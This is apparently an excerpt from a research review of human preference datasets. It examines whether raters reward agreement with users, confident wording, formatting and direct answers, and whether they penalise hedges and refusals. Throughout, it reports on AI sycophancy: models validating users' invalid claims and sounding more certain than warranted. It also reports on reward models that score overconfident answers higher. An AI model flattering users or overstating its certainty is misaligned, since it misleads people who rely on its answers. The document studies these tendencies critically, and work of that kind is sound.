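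The figures near 59% for agreement are similar to those for length, where the longer reply won in 58% of one set of HH-RLHF pairs, and the two effects may overlap. The comparisons don't adjust for length or quality, so a longer answer that validates the user could win because of its length or its agreement. In Chatbot Arena, where the two answers usually come from different models, a gap could also arise because stronger models happen to be more agreeable.

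### Where the preference for agreement appears

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validating answers is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. They argue that this undermines the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Their breakdown by type of claim supports their view better in some datasets than in others.

| Agreeability gap, in points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
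|---|---|---|---|
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid claims about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested claims about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF fits the conclusion fairly well, since its gap is large for valid claims and small for invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena does not fit, because its largest gap in the table is for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement does the most damage. That figure is uncertain because the study reports only that each cell has more than 100 pairs. With about 100 pairs, sampling error alone could be about 13 points in either direction. The true value behind the −2.3 in Community Alignment could easily be zero.

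The gap also depended on what the user seemed to want. Among Chatbot Arena users who made valid claims, it was +21.8 points when they were defensive or signalled that they wanted validation, compared with +13.4 when they invited criticism. When users made invalid claims and invited criticism, the gap was −3.5, so they slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The voters who reward agreement with invalid claims may therefore be mostly those who had made up their minds before asking.

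The grader also marked each answer yes or no for unwarranted agreement and for unwarranted pushback, such as strongly challenging a valid claim. For unwarranted agreement, the gaps were only +2.3 points in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment. But both answers had the same mark in 80% to 87% of the pairs, and excluding these ties gives a different impression.

| When the two answers had different marks | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
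|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with different marks for unwarranted agreement | 15.2% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Raters chose the answer with unwarranted agreement | 57.9% | 55.3% | 50.4% |
| Share of pairs with different marks for unwarranted pushback | 14.4% | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Raters chose the answer without unwarranted pushback | 59.0% | 74.1% | 60.7% |

When exactly one of two HH-RLHF replies agreed without good reason, raters picked it 58% of the time, nearly the same rate at which they picked the more agreeable reply in general. So the overall signal is weak largely because few pairs offered this choice. When a pair did, raters in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena tended to favor the reply that agreed without good reason. They also, rightly, disfavored replies that challenged a user who was correct, and this preference was at least as strong in HH-RLHF and much stronger in Chatbot Arena. A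 reward model trained on such labels learns both to reward unjustified agreement and to penalize unjustified challenges, and both push it toward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly warn that a dataset full of valid claims may reward validation for the right reason and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded.

### Why Community Alignment differs

Community Alignment is the best evidence against the idea that every dataset shares an agreement bias. Three of the Meta study's authors also helped create that dataset, so they have some stake in how good it looks, but they published enough detail to test several explanations.

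Community Alignment's raters came from five countries and worked in several languages, while Anthropic recruited its HH-RLHF raters in the United States. Language does not explain the difference, because the gap in the English part of Community Alignment was +0.7 points, even smaller than in the whole dataset. Nationality probably does not either, because the gap for valid factual claims was +3.4 points among Community Alignment's American raters, compared with +14.5 in HH-RLHF. On invalid factual claims, however, the American raters' gap was +10.1 points, so they may have favoured agreement where it was unwarranted. That figure is based on only about 125 choices, each compared with three rejected answers.

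Community Alignment also has more moral questions and more claims about the self. But its gap was much smaller even for valid factual claims alone, so the mix of topics can't fully explain the difference.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues favour the annotation protocol as the explanation. They suggest that visitors to Chatbot Arena may simply vote for the answer they like, while the value-sensitive setting of Community Alignment may encourage a more considered judgment. PRISM gave its raters an instruction similar to Community Alignment's, yet it supplied most of the advice queries in which Cheng and colleagues found a preference for validation. That counts slightly against the instructions as the cause, though the two studies measured different things and Cheng and colleagues did not report PRISM separately.

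The unusual way the candidate answers were produced is a more likely cause. Almost 70% of the comparisons were ties in agreeability, and the chosen answer was the single most agreeable of the four only 5.3% of the time. Even after dropping ties, which should correct for this, the more agreeable answer won only 52.5% of the time. But when answers are very similar, more of the differences a grader reports are mistakes, and random mistakes pull the result toward 50%. The design may also hide some agreement, because a rater could choose an answer that reflects values they hold but never stated, and a grader that looks for agreement with the user's claims would miss it.

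None of this evidence separates the effect of the raters from the effect of the answers they saw. Separating them would require showing Community Alignment's raters pairs from Chatbot Arena, or the reverse.

### Grading agreement with a language model

All of these results depend on a language model's grading of the conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked their grader against labels that three of them gave to 299 answers after discussing their disagreements. The grader matched the majority label on 92% of the answers. In all 24 mismatches, the grader labelled agreement as unwarranted and the majority did not, so some of the agreement that raters chose in the preference data and the grader labelled unwarranted was probably fine.

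A grader can also make the opposite mistake by failing to recognise a false claim and counting agreement with it as warranted. This would make raters look better than they are. Checking the grader's judgments against the authors' might not reveal the mistake if the authors missed the same errors.

Graders also disagreed with each other. The researchers repeated the analysis with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each on part of the data. For pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena that all three graders had judged, any two of them agreed on which answer was more validating, or that the answers tied, only 54% to 61% of the time. The published figures show that the overall result had the same direction across graders when ties are dropped.

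| More agreeable answer wins, ties dropped | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58.8% | 56.2% | 58.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 58.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% |
| Community Alignment | 52.5% | 51.6% | 56.0% |

With Gemini 3.1 Pro as grader, the result for Community Alignment is much closer to those for the other two datasets. "Weak" describes the preference for agreement that the graders could detect. If much of the disagreement between graders is random error, the true preference is stronger than any of these figures indicate, in all three datasets.

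Sharma and colleagues' regression, the later ELEPHANT analysis and the Meta study all use HH-RLHF, so they are not independent. Across separate sources of human labels, a preference for agreement or validation appears in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, probably in PRISM, and barely in Community Alignment.

### Other sources of sycophancy

Raters' preference for agreement may not be the main reason a chatbot flatters. Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects when they used Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic had trained partly on human labels, to choose the best of up to 32 answers. This selection made some kinds of sycophancy less common, while reinforcement learning made some kinds more common. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, found that selecting answers with a different reward model, trained on human and synthetic preferences, made feedback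 on poems more sycophantic.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Before preference training, the models had learned to imitate example answers, and their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In all three model families, the preferred answers in the training data scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. But the example answers outnumbered the preference pairs by at least seven to one and scored about as high on average.

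These models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. Human preferences could also have entered through the example answers, because more advanced chatbots, already trained on preferences, wrote many of them.

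## Confident and hedged wording in preference labels

Raters who prefer a confident tone might favour emphatic certainty ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott") over a plain statement ("It's Nouakchott"), or they might only mark down answers that express doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott"). The first preference would teach a chatbot to sound emphatic, and the second would teach it to leave out expressions of doubt. An analysis can distinguish the two only if it treats plain statements as a separate category.

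### Hedges and strengtheners in four datasets

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) first asked nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models 284 multiple-choice questions, and from the replies compiled 76 expressions of certainty ("strengtheners") and 105 of uncertainty ("hedges"). When prompted to show how sure they were, most models used strengtheners more often than hedges, and 47% of the answers with strengtheners were wrong.

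To find out where this came from, the researchers searched for confident and hedged wording in WebGPT, OpenAI's summarisation feedback, HH-RLHF and a synthetic dataset. They also tested an OpenAssistant reward model trained on those four datasets, and asked people which wordings they would rely on.

| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | Average score from the reward model | How often people relied on it |
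|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | Not given | Not given | 4.03 | 86.3% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 0.82 | 89.4% |
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | −1.86 | 9.5% |

Both differences between chosen and rejected texts are statistically significant but small. If a dataset has equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, these rates mean that raters chose 47.1% of the texts containing a hedge and 48.0% of those containing a strengthener. Length probably doesn't explain the result, because longer texts have more room for hedges and raters in most of these datasets chose the longer text slightly more often. That should have made hedges more common in the chosen texts.

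Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters have a bias against doubt but none in favour of certainty. Plain texts won 9% more often than texts with strengtheners, which is fairly clear evidence that raters did not reward emphasis. The evidence for a special penalty on doubt is weaker. Hedged texts lost to plain texts by the same 9%, and to texts with strengtheners by 8%. These three results are inconsistent under the Bradley-Terry model, where two wordings that lose to plain text by the same margin should tie with each other. The most likely reason is that the three comparisons involve different prompts and answers. Pairs that compare a strengthener with a hedge must also be rare, perhaps a few in every thousand.

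The published figures pool all four datasets, so readers cannot tell whether the pattern holds in each one. HH-RLHF is by far the largest of the three human datasets and could account for most of the pattern. The fourth dataset is synthetic, so it presumably provides little evidence about human raters.

### What the reward model and the reliance experiment add

For the reward-model test, Zhou and colleagues asked for the capitals of various countries and scored replies that each began with one of 30 common wordings. Hedges scored 5.89 points below plain statements. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model predicted that raters would choose the plain statement more than 99% of the time, though the labels favoured plain text only slightly. Some of this exaggeration may have arisen because the short replies were unlike most of the training data. The reward model was trained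 on the same labels, so its scores are not independent evidence about raters.

The scores do help explain the chatbots' wording. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version trained on example answers used more hedges than strengtheners, while the version trained with RLHF used more strengtheners than hedges. A reward like OpenAssistant's would discourage both, but hedges more, so a chatbot told to state its certainty would tend to pick a strengthener. RLHF may not be the only cause. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that such wording also varies across the texts and example answers that models learn from before RLHF.

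The reliance experiment had only 25 participants, all in the United States. They saw 106 questions about obscure capitals, each with only the opening words of an answer from an AI called Marvin, and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements almost as often as on emphatic ones, which suggests that people hear confidence in any answer that doesn't express doubt, so a chatbot can sound sure just by leaving out hedges.

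Milder wording fell in between, with participants relying on "I think it's" 44% of the time and "Maybe it's" 16%. Many phrases in the hedge category expressed much more doubt, such as "I'm not entirely certain, maybe it's", which nobody relied on. The category's 9.5% average is therefore a poor guide to how people respond to mild hedges.

The experiment also doesn't show that people dislike hedges, since looking up an answer is a sensible response when Marvin hedges. In a follow-up with 25 new participants, Marvin gave 50 answers and hedged only when it was wrong. Participants could see whether each answer had been right, and their decisions were 97% accurate. Another group saw five emphatic wrong answers among the first 20. They relied on those answers 73% of the time, and their decisions in the remaining 30 rounds were only 86% accurate. A third group saw five correct answers with needless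 hedges, and its accuracy recovered to 98%. Overconfidence did more lasting harm than needless hedging, at least over 50 rounds of trivia.

Needless hedges may lead people to reject correct answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedges placed only on an AI's mistakes cut people's acceptance of those mistakes from 59% to 34% and left acceptance of correct answers nearly unchanged. When the AI chose where to hedge, people accepted 49% of the correct answers it wrongly hedged, compared with 87% without hedging, though the differences in that part of the study were not statistically significant overall. Likewise, a rater who cannot check a fact may mark down a hedged answer because they take the hedge as a sign that the answer is wrong.

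### Chatbot Arena and PRISM

Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, reported that Chatbot Arena users clearly disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits. A later analysis found the same tendency in 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024. For each pair of answers, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash say which showed more of a trait, such as making confident statements, and compared this with the user's vote. Their measure of a trait's strength is

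$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o - 0.5}{0.5}$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which both the grader and the voter picked a side, and $p_o$ is the share of those pairs in which they picked the same one. Like the agreeability gap, strength multiplies out to the share of pairs in which the answer with more of the trait won, minus the share in which it lost.

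| Trait of the answer | Strength in Chatbot Arena, in points |
|---|---|
| More verbose | +16 |
| More factually correct | +11 |
| Makes more confident statements | +10 |
| Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty more | −5 |
| Refuses to answer | −5 |
| More avoidant tone | −7 |

The +10 for confident statements does not necessarily contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found no reward for strengtheners. Gemini judged which of two answers was more confident, so a plain statement would count as the confident one beside a hedged answer, and a penalty for doubt alone could produce a positive score. The scores also do not adjust for length or correctness, although longer answers contain more statements and correct answers may sound surer.

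As with agreement, the −5 for admitting limits or uncertainty could reflect a strong aversion if many pairs tied on this trait. If only one pair in ten differed, the answer admitting more lost 75% of the time, compared with 52.5% if every pair differed.

Findeis and colleagues describe PRISM as similar to Chatbot Arena on confidence. Because the two datasets differ in both raters and prompts, this similarity is better evidence that the preference recurs than the pooled counts from the older datasets. However, the same grader labelled the traits in both, so any mistakes it makes in recognising confidence would affect both results.

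### Reward models and stated confidence

Some chatbots state their confidence as a number, and Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how such numbers affect reward models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a line to each answer stating its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. When two copies of the same answer differed only in that number, the reward models consistently gave the copy with the higher number a better score, even when the answer was labelled as the worse one in RewardBench. When the worse answer in a pair had high confidence and the better one had low confidence, the models preferred the worse answer much more often.

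The link to human raters is indirect. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no stated confidence scores, so the reward models must have generalized from other material. The labels may have favored answers that expressed less doubt, or the models may simply have learned to associate high numbers with good answers.

Their remedy is further training on copies of the same answer:

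$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(R(c,h)-R(c,l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(R(r,l)-R(r,h)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $c$ and $r$ are the chosen and rejected answers, and $h$ and $l$ are high and low stated confidence. The penalty falls when the reward model scores chosen answers higher with high confidence and rejected answers higher with low confidence. In RLHF on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the method reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on school mathematics problems by 6.44 points compared with ordinary RLHF. It treats the chosen answer as the one that deserves confidence, so if raters had chosen a fluent but false answer, the reward model would learn to give higher scores to certainty about it.

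Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a similar test with words instead of numbers. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions with known solutions, and compared five reward models with the ranking a good judge should give:

$$R(\text{correct}) \ge R(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge R(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge R(\text{wrong})$$

Adding a hedge to the correct answer reduced how often the models scored it above a wrong one by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested and 22.6 to 30.6 points for four newer models. Part of that difference arises because the OpenAssistant model was already close to guessing on some of the tests, so its accuracy had little room to fall. But the newer models also did worse at scoring a hedged wrong answer above the same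 answer without the hedge. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, they did this between 2% and 28% of the time, compared with 38% for the OpenAssistant model.

The one exception was on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers, where one of the newer models preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time. So the penalty for expressing doubt is widespread in current reward models but varies with the model and the questions. It is unclear how much of the penalty came from human labels, since it could also have come from AI feedback or the underlying language model.

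### Hedged answers that are also less useful

A hedged answer often differs from the answer it is compared with in more than tone. The hedges that Zhou and colleagues collected include "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and "I don't know", which can introduce a guess or replace an answer. Those two phrases made up about 14% of the uses of the 20 most common hedges in the chatbots' replies. If a rater rejects a reply that never answers the question, that choice is not evidence of a bias about tone.

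A small number of partial refusals could explain the label counts. Suppose raters chose replies with ordinary hedges 50% of the time but chose partial refusals only 20% of the time. If one hedged reply in ten were a partial refusal, raters would choose 47% of hedged replies overall, which matches the rate in the datasets.

The 20% is an assumption, but Chatbot Arena voters seem to be at least that severe. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites an analysis of about 50,000 votes by Pasch (2025), in which answers that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for other answers. The analysis did not adjust for other differences between the answers. HH-RLHF's harmlessness comparisons may show the opposite tendency, since their raters had reason to prefer a refusal.

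People may even prefer a false answer to no answer. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. Explaining refusals raised satisfaction with them, from an average of 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were infrequent. A label analysis that groups bare refusals, explained refusals and hedged answers together would miss this difference.

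A chatbot's replies vary at random, so the same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev compares what users do next in each case, which separates the effect of the refusal from that of the request. In seven of 13 combinations of model and conversation log, users were 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal. The other six showed no clear effect. Kireyev suggests using the same design to study hedging. This would keep hard questions, which get more hedged replies, from distorting the comparison, but a hedged reply could still contain less information than an unhedged one to the same question.

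A label analysis would therefore need to record at least whether each answer was correct, how much it told the user and whether it refused. A suitable regression would be

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(A \text{ beats } B)}{\Pr(B \text{ beats } A)} = \beta_1\Delta h + \beta_2\Delta(hw) + \beta_3\Delta w + \beta_4\Delta i + \beta_5\Delta f + \beta_6\Delta \ell$$

where $\Delta$ is the value for answer A minus the value for answer B, $h$ is 1 for a hedged answer, $w$ is 1 for a wrong one, $i$ is the amount of information, $f$ is 1 for a refusal and $\ell$ is length. The effect of a hedge is $\beta_1$ on a correct answer and $\beta_1+\beta_2$ on a wrong one. A negative $\beta_1$ is no proof of bias, because a correct answer is usually better without a hedge. A negative $\beta_1+\beta_2$ would be much stronger evidence, since it would mean that raters preferred a falsehood without a warning to the same falsehood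 with one.

None of the label studies above separates these cases. Separating them would require questions with checkable answers, which are rare in datasets of open conversation. Answer pairs that differ only in a hedge are even rarer, so researchers would probably have to write them, much as Hosking and colleagues varied the assertiveness of answers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023).

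## One analysis applied to seven datasets

The studies of length, agreement and hedging each used their own measure, so an apparent difference between two datasets could be due to the methods. Movva and colleagues avoided this problem by applying one procedure to seven datasets. Five are familiar: Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM and a later version of Stanford's Reddit data. The others are PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrates on harmful requests, and the answer pairs used in Tülu 3's preference training. The researchers did not decide in advance which features to test, so they could find preferences they weren't looking for.

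### From two answers to 32 features

An OpenAI model first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's gives

$$e_\Delta = e_A - e_B$$

A reader cannot interpret the individual numbers in $e_\Delta$. Movva and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses the difference into 32 numbers and approximately rebuilds it from them. On average, only about four of the 32 can be nonzero for a given pair. This restriction makes each number more likely to represent one recognisable way in which answers differ, such as the use of headings. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does. They trained a separate network for each dataset, so the features differ between datasets.

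To put each feature into words, GPT-5 read five pairs with high values for it and described how one answer differed from the other. GPT-5 mini then applied that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers kept the feature only if these judgments correlated significantly with the network's values. Between 16 and 31 of the 32 features passed, depending on the dataset.

Finally, a separate regression for each feature relates it to the raters' choices:

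$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell_\Delta)}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count, and $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the labels when length is held constant. The researchers report this as a change in win rate, which is A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature, minus its chance when B has more. If the answer with more of the feature wins a share $w$ of such pairs, the change is roughly $2w - 1$. A change of −14 points therefore means this answer wins about 43% of the time, not 36%.

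The features predict choices fairly well. On average they recovered 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, with a range from 93% for Chatbot Arena to 30% for HH-RLHF. Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices in writing. About 60% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the four features active in that pair, compared with 33% for four random inactive features. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version covering six datasets, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of what embeddings could predict.

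### Biases that a dataset cannot reveal

The first two steps use no labels, so researchers can list which preferences a dataset can measure before paying any raters. The features missing from a dataset matter as much as those it has. None of Community Alignment's 31 features concerns refusing to answer or admitting ignorance, presumably because its answers rarely differed in that way, so researchers can't use it to test whether raters penalize doubt. HH-RLHF has no feature for headings, lists or bold text, so its labels provide little information about formatting preferences.

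A feature can also vary too rarely for its effect to be measured. If it differs in $n$ pairs, the margin of error on the change in win rate is about $2/\sqrt{n}$. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, a feature that differs in 1% of them has a margin of about 20 points, which would hide most of the effects in this study. If it differs in 23% of them, the margin is about four points.

The most serious gap in the seven lists is agreement with the user. No feature describes it, though raters in several of these datasets seem to favour it. The lists probably miss it because the autoencoder received the answers without the prompts. A sentence defending a tax cut agrees with one user and contradicts another, but its embedding is the same in both cases. Movva and colleagues tried adding information about the prompt and found little benefit on average. But on HH-RLHF, where Sharma and colleagues had detected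 belief matching, letting the prompt and answer interact raised predictive accuracy from 0.647 to 0.674, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The absence of agreement from the lists is therefore not evidence that raters are indifferent to it.

The response options impose a further limit. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that PRISM's scores from 1 to 100 show how far apart a rater placed two answers, while Community Alignment's raters only picked a favourite, so we can't know how they would have ranked the other three. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also warns against treating choices as a direct record of what people want.

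### Directness and formatting

Two preferences recurred across the datasets. Raters favoured direct, on-topic answers, and they favoured structured formatting over paragraphs of prose.

The effects of directness were often large. Concrete, practical suggestions gained 36 points in Community Alignment, and concise, direct advice gained 31 on Reddit. In PRISM, an informative answer of several sentences gained 44 points over a refusal or a brief acknowledgement. HH-RLHF raters preferred direct advice to a clarifying question by only 7 points. There is little reason to call these preferences biases, since people who ask a question usually want an answer.

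It is harder to judge whether a preference for formatting is a bias. In Community Alignment, answers written as prose instead of a list did 48 points worse, winning only about a quarter of the time. In Chatbot Arena, where 45% of pairs differed in their use of headings, lists and bold text, answers with this formatting did 19 points better. Length can't easily explain these effects, because the regression adjusts for it. But lists may make an answer easier to use, and we can't tell from the labels whether raters valued that benefit or just liked tidy-looking text. Raters didn't always prefer lists, however. In both Chatbot Arena and PRISM, one of the learned features describes answers without lists, and those answers did slightly better, by 6 and 5 points.

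### Doubt and certainty

The same procedure found several features related to confidence. The last column shows how often the two answers in a pair differed on the feature.

| Feature of the answer | Dataset | Change in win rate, in points | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers | Chatbot Arena | −21 | 22% |
| Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | HH-RLHF | −14 | 23% |
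| Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | PRISM | −10 | 12% |
| Won't express opinions on controversial topics | PRISM | −14 | 20% |
| Asserts definite opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | PRISM | −8 | 22% |
| Gives a definite, unqualified answer | Reddit | +8 | 12% |
| Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | Community Alignment | +1 | 12% |

Doubtful or evasive answers lost in Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and PRISM, which differ in their raters, recruitment and most of the models that wrote the answers. This is some of the best evidence that at least part of confidence bias is shared across datasets. It also fits independent measurements by Findeis and colleagues in *Feedback Forensics*. Multiplying a change in win rate by the share of pairs puts it on roughly the same scale as their trait strengths. For cautious framing in Chatbot Arena, the product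 is about −5 points, the same as their figure for acknowledging limitations or uncertainty. The match is worse for formatting, where the product is about 9 points and their figure is 17, perhaps because *Feedback Forensics* did not adjust for length.

However, these features, like the hedges that Zhou and colleagues counted, mix doubt with failure to answer. PKU-SafeRLHF partly separates the two. In that dataset, a definite answer gained 9 points over hedging or refusing, and tentative wording gained 3 over assertive wording. Both effects could be noise, because only seven of the dataset's 16 features had statistically significant effects, and seven had larger effects than either of these. If they are real, they suggest that raters mind evasion more than tentative wording.

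Definite answers gained 8 points on Reddit and definite opinions lost 8 on PRISM, but these are different features. PRISM's raters often discussed abortion, religion and other contentious subjects, and they penalised both replies that took a firm side and replies that declined to say anything. Neutral discussions of religion gained 9 points. The raters seem to have wanted substance with some balance. A reply can state facts confidently without taking a side, which may be why Findeis and colleagues found that PRISM's raters, like Chatbot Arena's, preferred confident statements.

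So the penalty for not answering looks fairly general, while the reward for sounding certain depends on the question. Community Alignment is consistent with this, since its raters barely minded answers that depended on the user's circumstances. "It depends" is often the right answer to a request for advice, and it doesn't have to express doubt.

### Tone, criticism and affirmation

Each dataset has its own list of features, so the lists can't be compared exactly. Movva and colleagues therefore chose 12 general features and had GPT-5 mini judge which answer showed more of each, in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. They left out any dataset in which a feature differed in fewer than 5% of pairs. At that threshold the margin of error is still about nine points, so the smaller effects are uncertain.

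The effect of tone changed direction between datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena, and less likely in HH-RLHF and PRISM. Similarly, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred informal language, while PRISM's raters disliked it, and that dislike was the largest of the 12 effects in PRISM. Findeis and colleagues, using a different judge, also found that PRISM's raters favoured politer and less casual language than Chatbot Arena's.

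A critical stance that stressed harms and negative consequences helped an answer on Reddit and hurt it in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues call this feature anti-sycophantic, which would make the Reddit result a reversal of agreement bias. One reason to doubt that reading is that Reddit's voters mostly judge replies to someone else's post, whereas Community Alignment's raters judged replies to their own prompts. Reddit's voters could enjoy criticism of a stranger and still prefer affirmation for themselves.

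The other reason is that criticism in Community Alignment was often aimed at something other than the user. The closest feature in that dataset's own list, an optimistic framing that leaves out social and systemic critique, gained 12 points. Emphasis on environmental sustainability lost 34. In one example, a user wanted ideas for a formal outfit, and the rejected reply recommended renting or buying second-hand to help the environment. About 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so they probably found the advice irrelevant rather than being hostile to environmentalism.

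Affirmation and encouragement come closer to what sycophancy means, and here too the datasets disagree.

| Feature of the answer | Dataset | Change in win rate, in points | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance | Reddit | +10 | 18% |
| Generic emotional support instead of practical advice | PRISM | +7 | 11% |
| Affirmation or good wishes | HH-RLHF | 0 | 11% |
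| Substantive advice instead of brief, enthusiastic affirmation | HH-RLHF | +6 | 23% |
| Practical steps instead of advice about mindset | Community Alignment | +17 | 15% |
| Focus on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | Community Alignment | −5 | 10% |

Raters on Reddit and in PRISM favoured support over practical help, while those in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment favoured practical help. The PRISM result fits the preference for emotional validation that Cheng and colleagues found in advice queries, most of which came from PRISM. But the datasets may differ in the alternatives that raters compared with supportive answers. Raters who prefer support to a lecture could still prefer a useful list of steps to support. None of these features measures whether the user deserved the affirmation.

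The clearest reversal between datasets was over refusals, though it concerns safety more than tone. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request reduced preference for a response by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset, even though many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. In HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests reduced preference by 14 points. The task is an obvious cause of the HH-RLHF result, since some of Anthropic's workers were judging harmfulness.

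### Why a reversal need not come from the raters

Using the same analysis on every dataset removes one source of disagreement between them, but the prompts, answers and raters all still differ at once. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the claims users made in HH-RLHF were mostly factual, and that Chatbot Arena had the largest share of users who were not open to being challenged. If one dataset contained idle questions and another contained questions about abortion, the same raters could like jokes in the first and dislike them in the second, and the analysis would report a reversal between the two datasets.

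Effect sizes are even harder to compare across datasets than directions. The PRISM regressions used only the top-ranked and bottom-ranked replies to each message. For Reddit, Movva and colleagues kept a pair only if the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. Both rules select pairs with clear preferences, which probably enlarges the effects. Chatbot Arena's pairs were not filtered this way, so an 8-point effect there may reflect a stronger preference than an 8-point effect on Reddit.

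The researchers also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, because correctness might have outweighed everything else in the choice. That makes sense for studying taste, but it excludes many of the cases where confidence bias would do the most harm, in which raters choose between a confident wrong answer and a hesitant correct one. They removed non-English prompts too, which excludes much of Community Alignment. The labels in the Tülu 3 mixture came from a language model, so that dataset offers no direct evidence about human raters.

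Movva and colleagues acknowledge that all the effects are correlations, and that a model can learn a feature from the labels even if that feature played no part in the raters' decisions. The verbal descriptions are also imprecise. PRISM's list includes three features about avoiding personal opinions, with effects of −14, −8 and +5 points. On Reddit, a "long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" gained 29 points, while "detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lost 10. Those two features must differ in some way that GPT-5's descriptions missed, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any single small effect. The averages also hide disagreement between individual raters, which the researchers measured separately in Community Alignment.

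### Inverse Constitutional AI

An older method starts from the labels instead of the answers. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) showed a language model pairs of answers and the human choice for each pair, then asked it for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". They grouped similar proposals and kept one from each group. A language model then applied each principle to the data, and the researchers counted how often the model's choice matched the rater's.

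Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, using ten features from each method for each of five datasets. With length controlled, 43 of their 50 features predicted the labels significantly, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. When one regression included both sets, the counts were 34 and 21, so each set had predictive information that the other lacked. Inverse Constitutional AI, the older method, tended to produce broad principles, such as answering with specifics, and in this test it missed the preference for formatting in Chatbot Arena. It can find such preferences when it generates more candidates. Findeis and colleagues used it to generate 400 principles, picked out those that looked like biases and tested them on about 13,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, PRISM and AlpacaEval, a smaller dataset of human comparisons.

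| Principle: choose the answer that ... | Chatbot Arena, matches the rater | Chatbot Arena, share of pairs where it applies | PRISM, matches the rater | PRISM, share of pairs where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy | 57.1% | 97.1% | 57.7% | 96.9% |
| uses a numbered list | 62.3% | 45.5% | 71.6% | 17.7% |
| takes a definitive stance without nuance | 57.1% | 11.4% | 49.1% | 31.2% |
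| emphasises neutrality over information | 40.8% | 10.2% | 58.0% | 46.2% |
| is overly general and vague | 26.8% | 9.6% | 26.1% | 23.1% |

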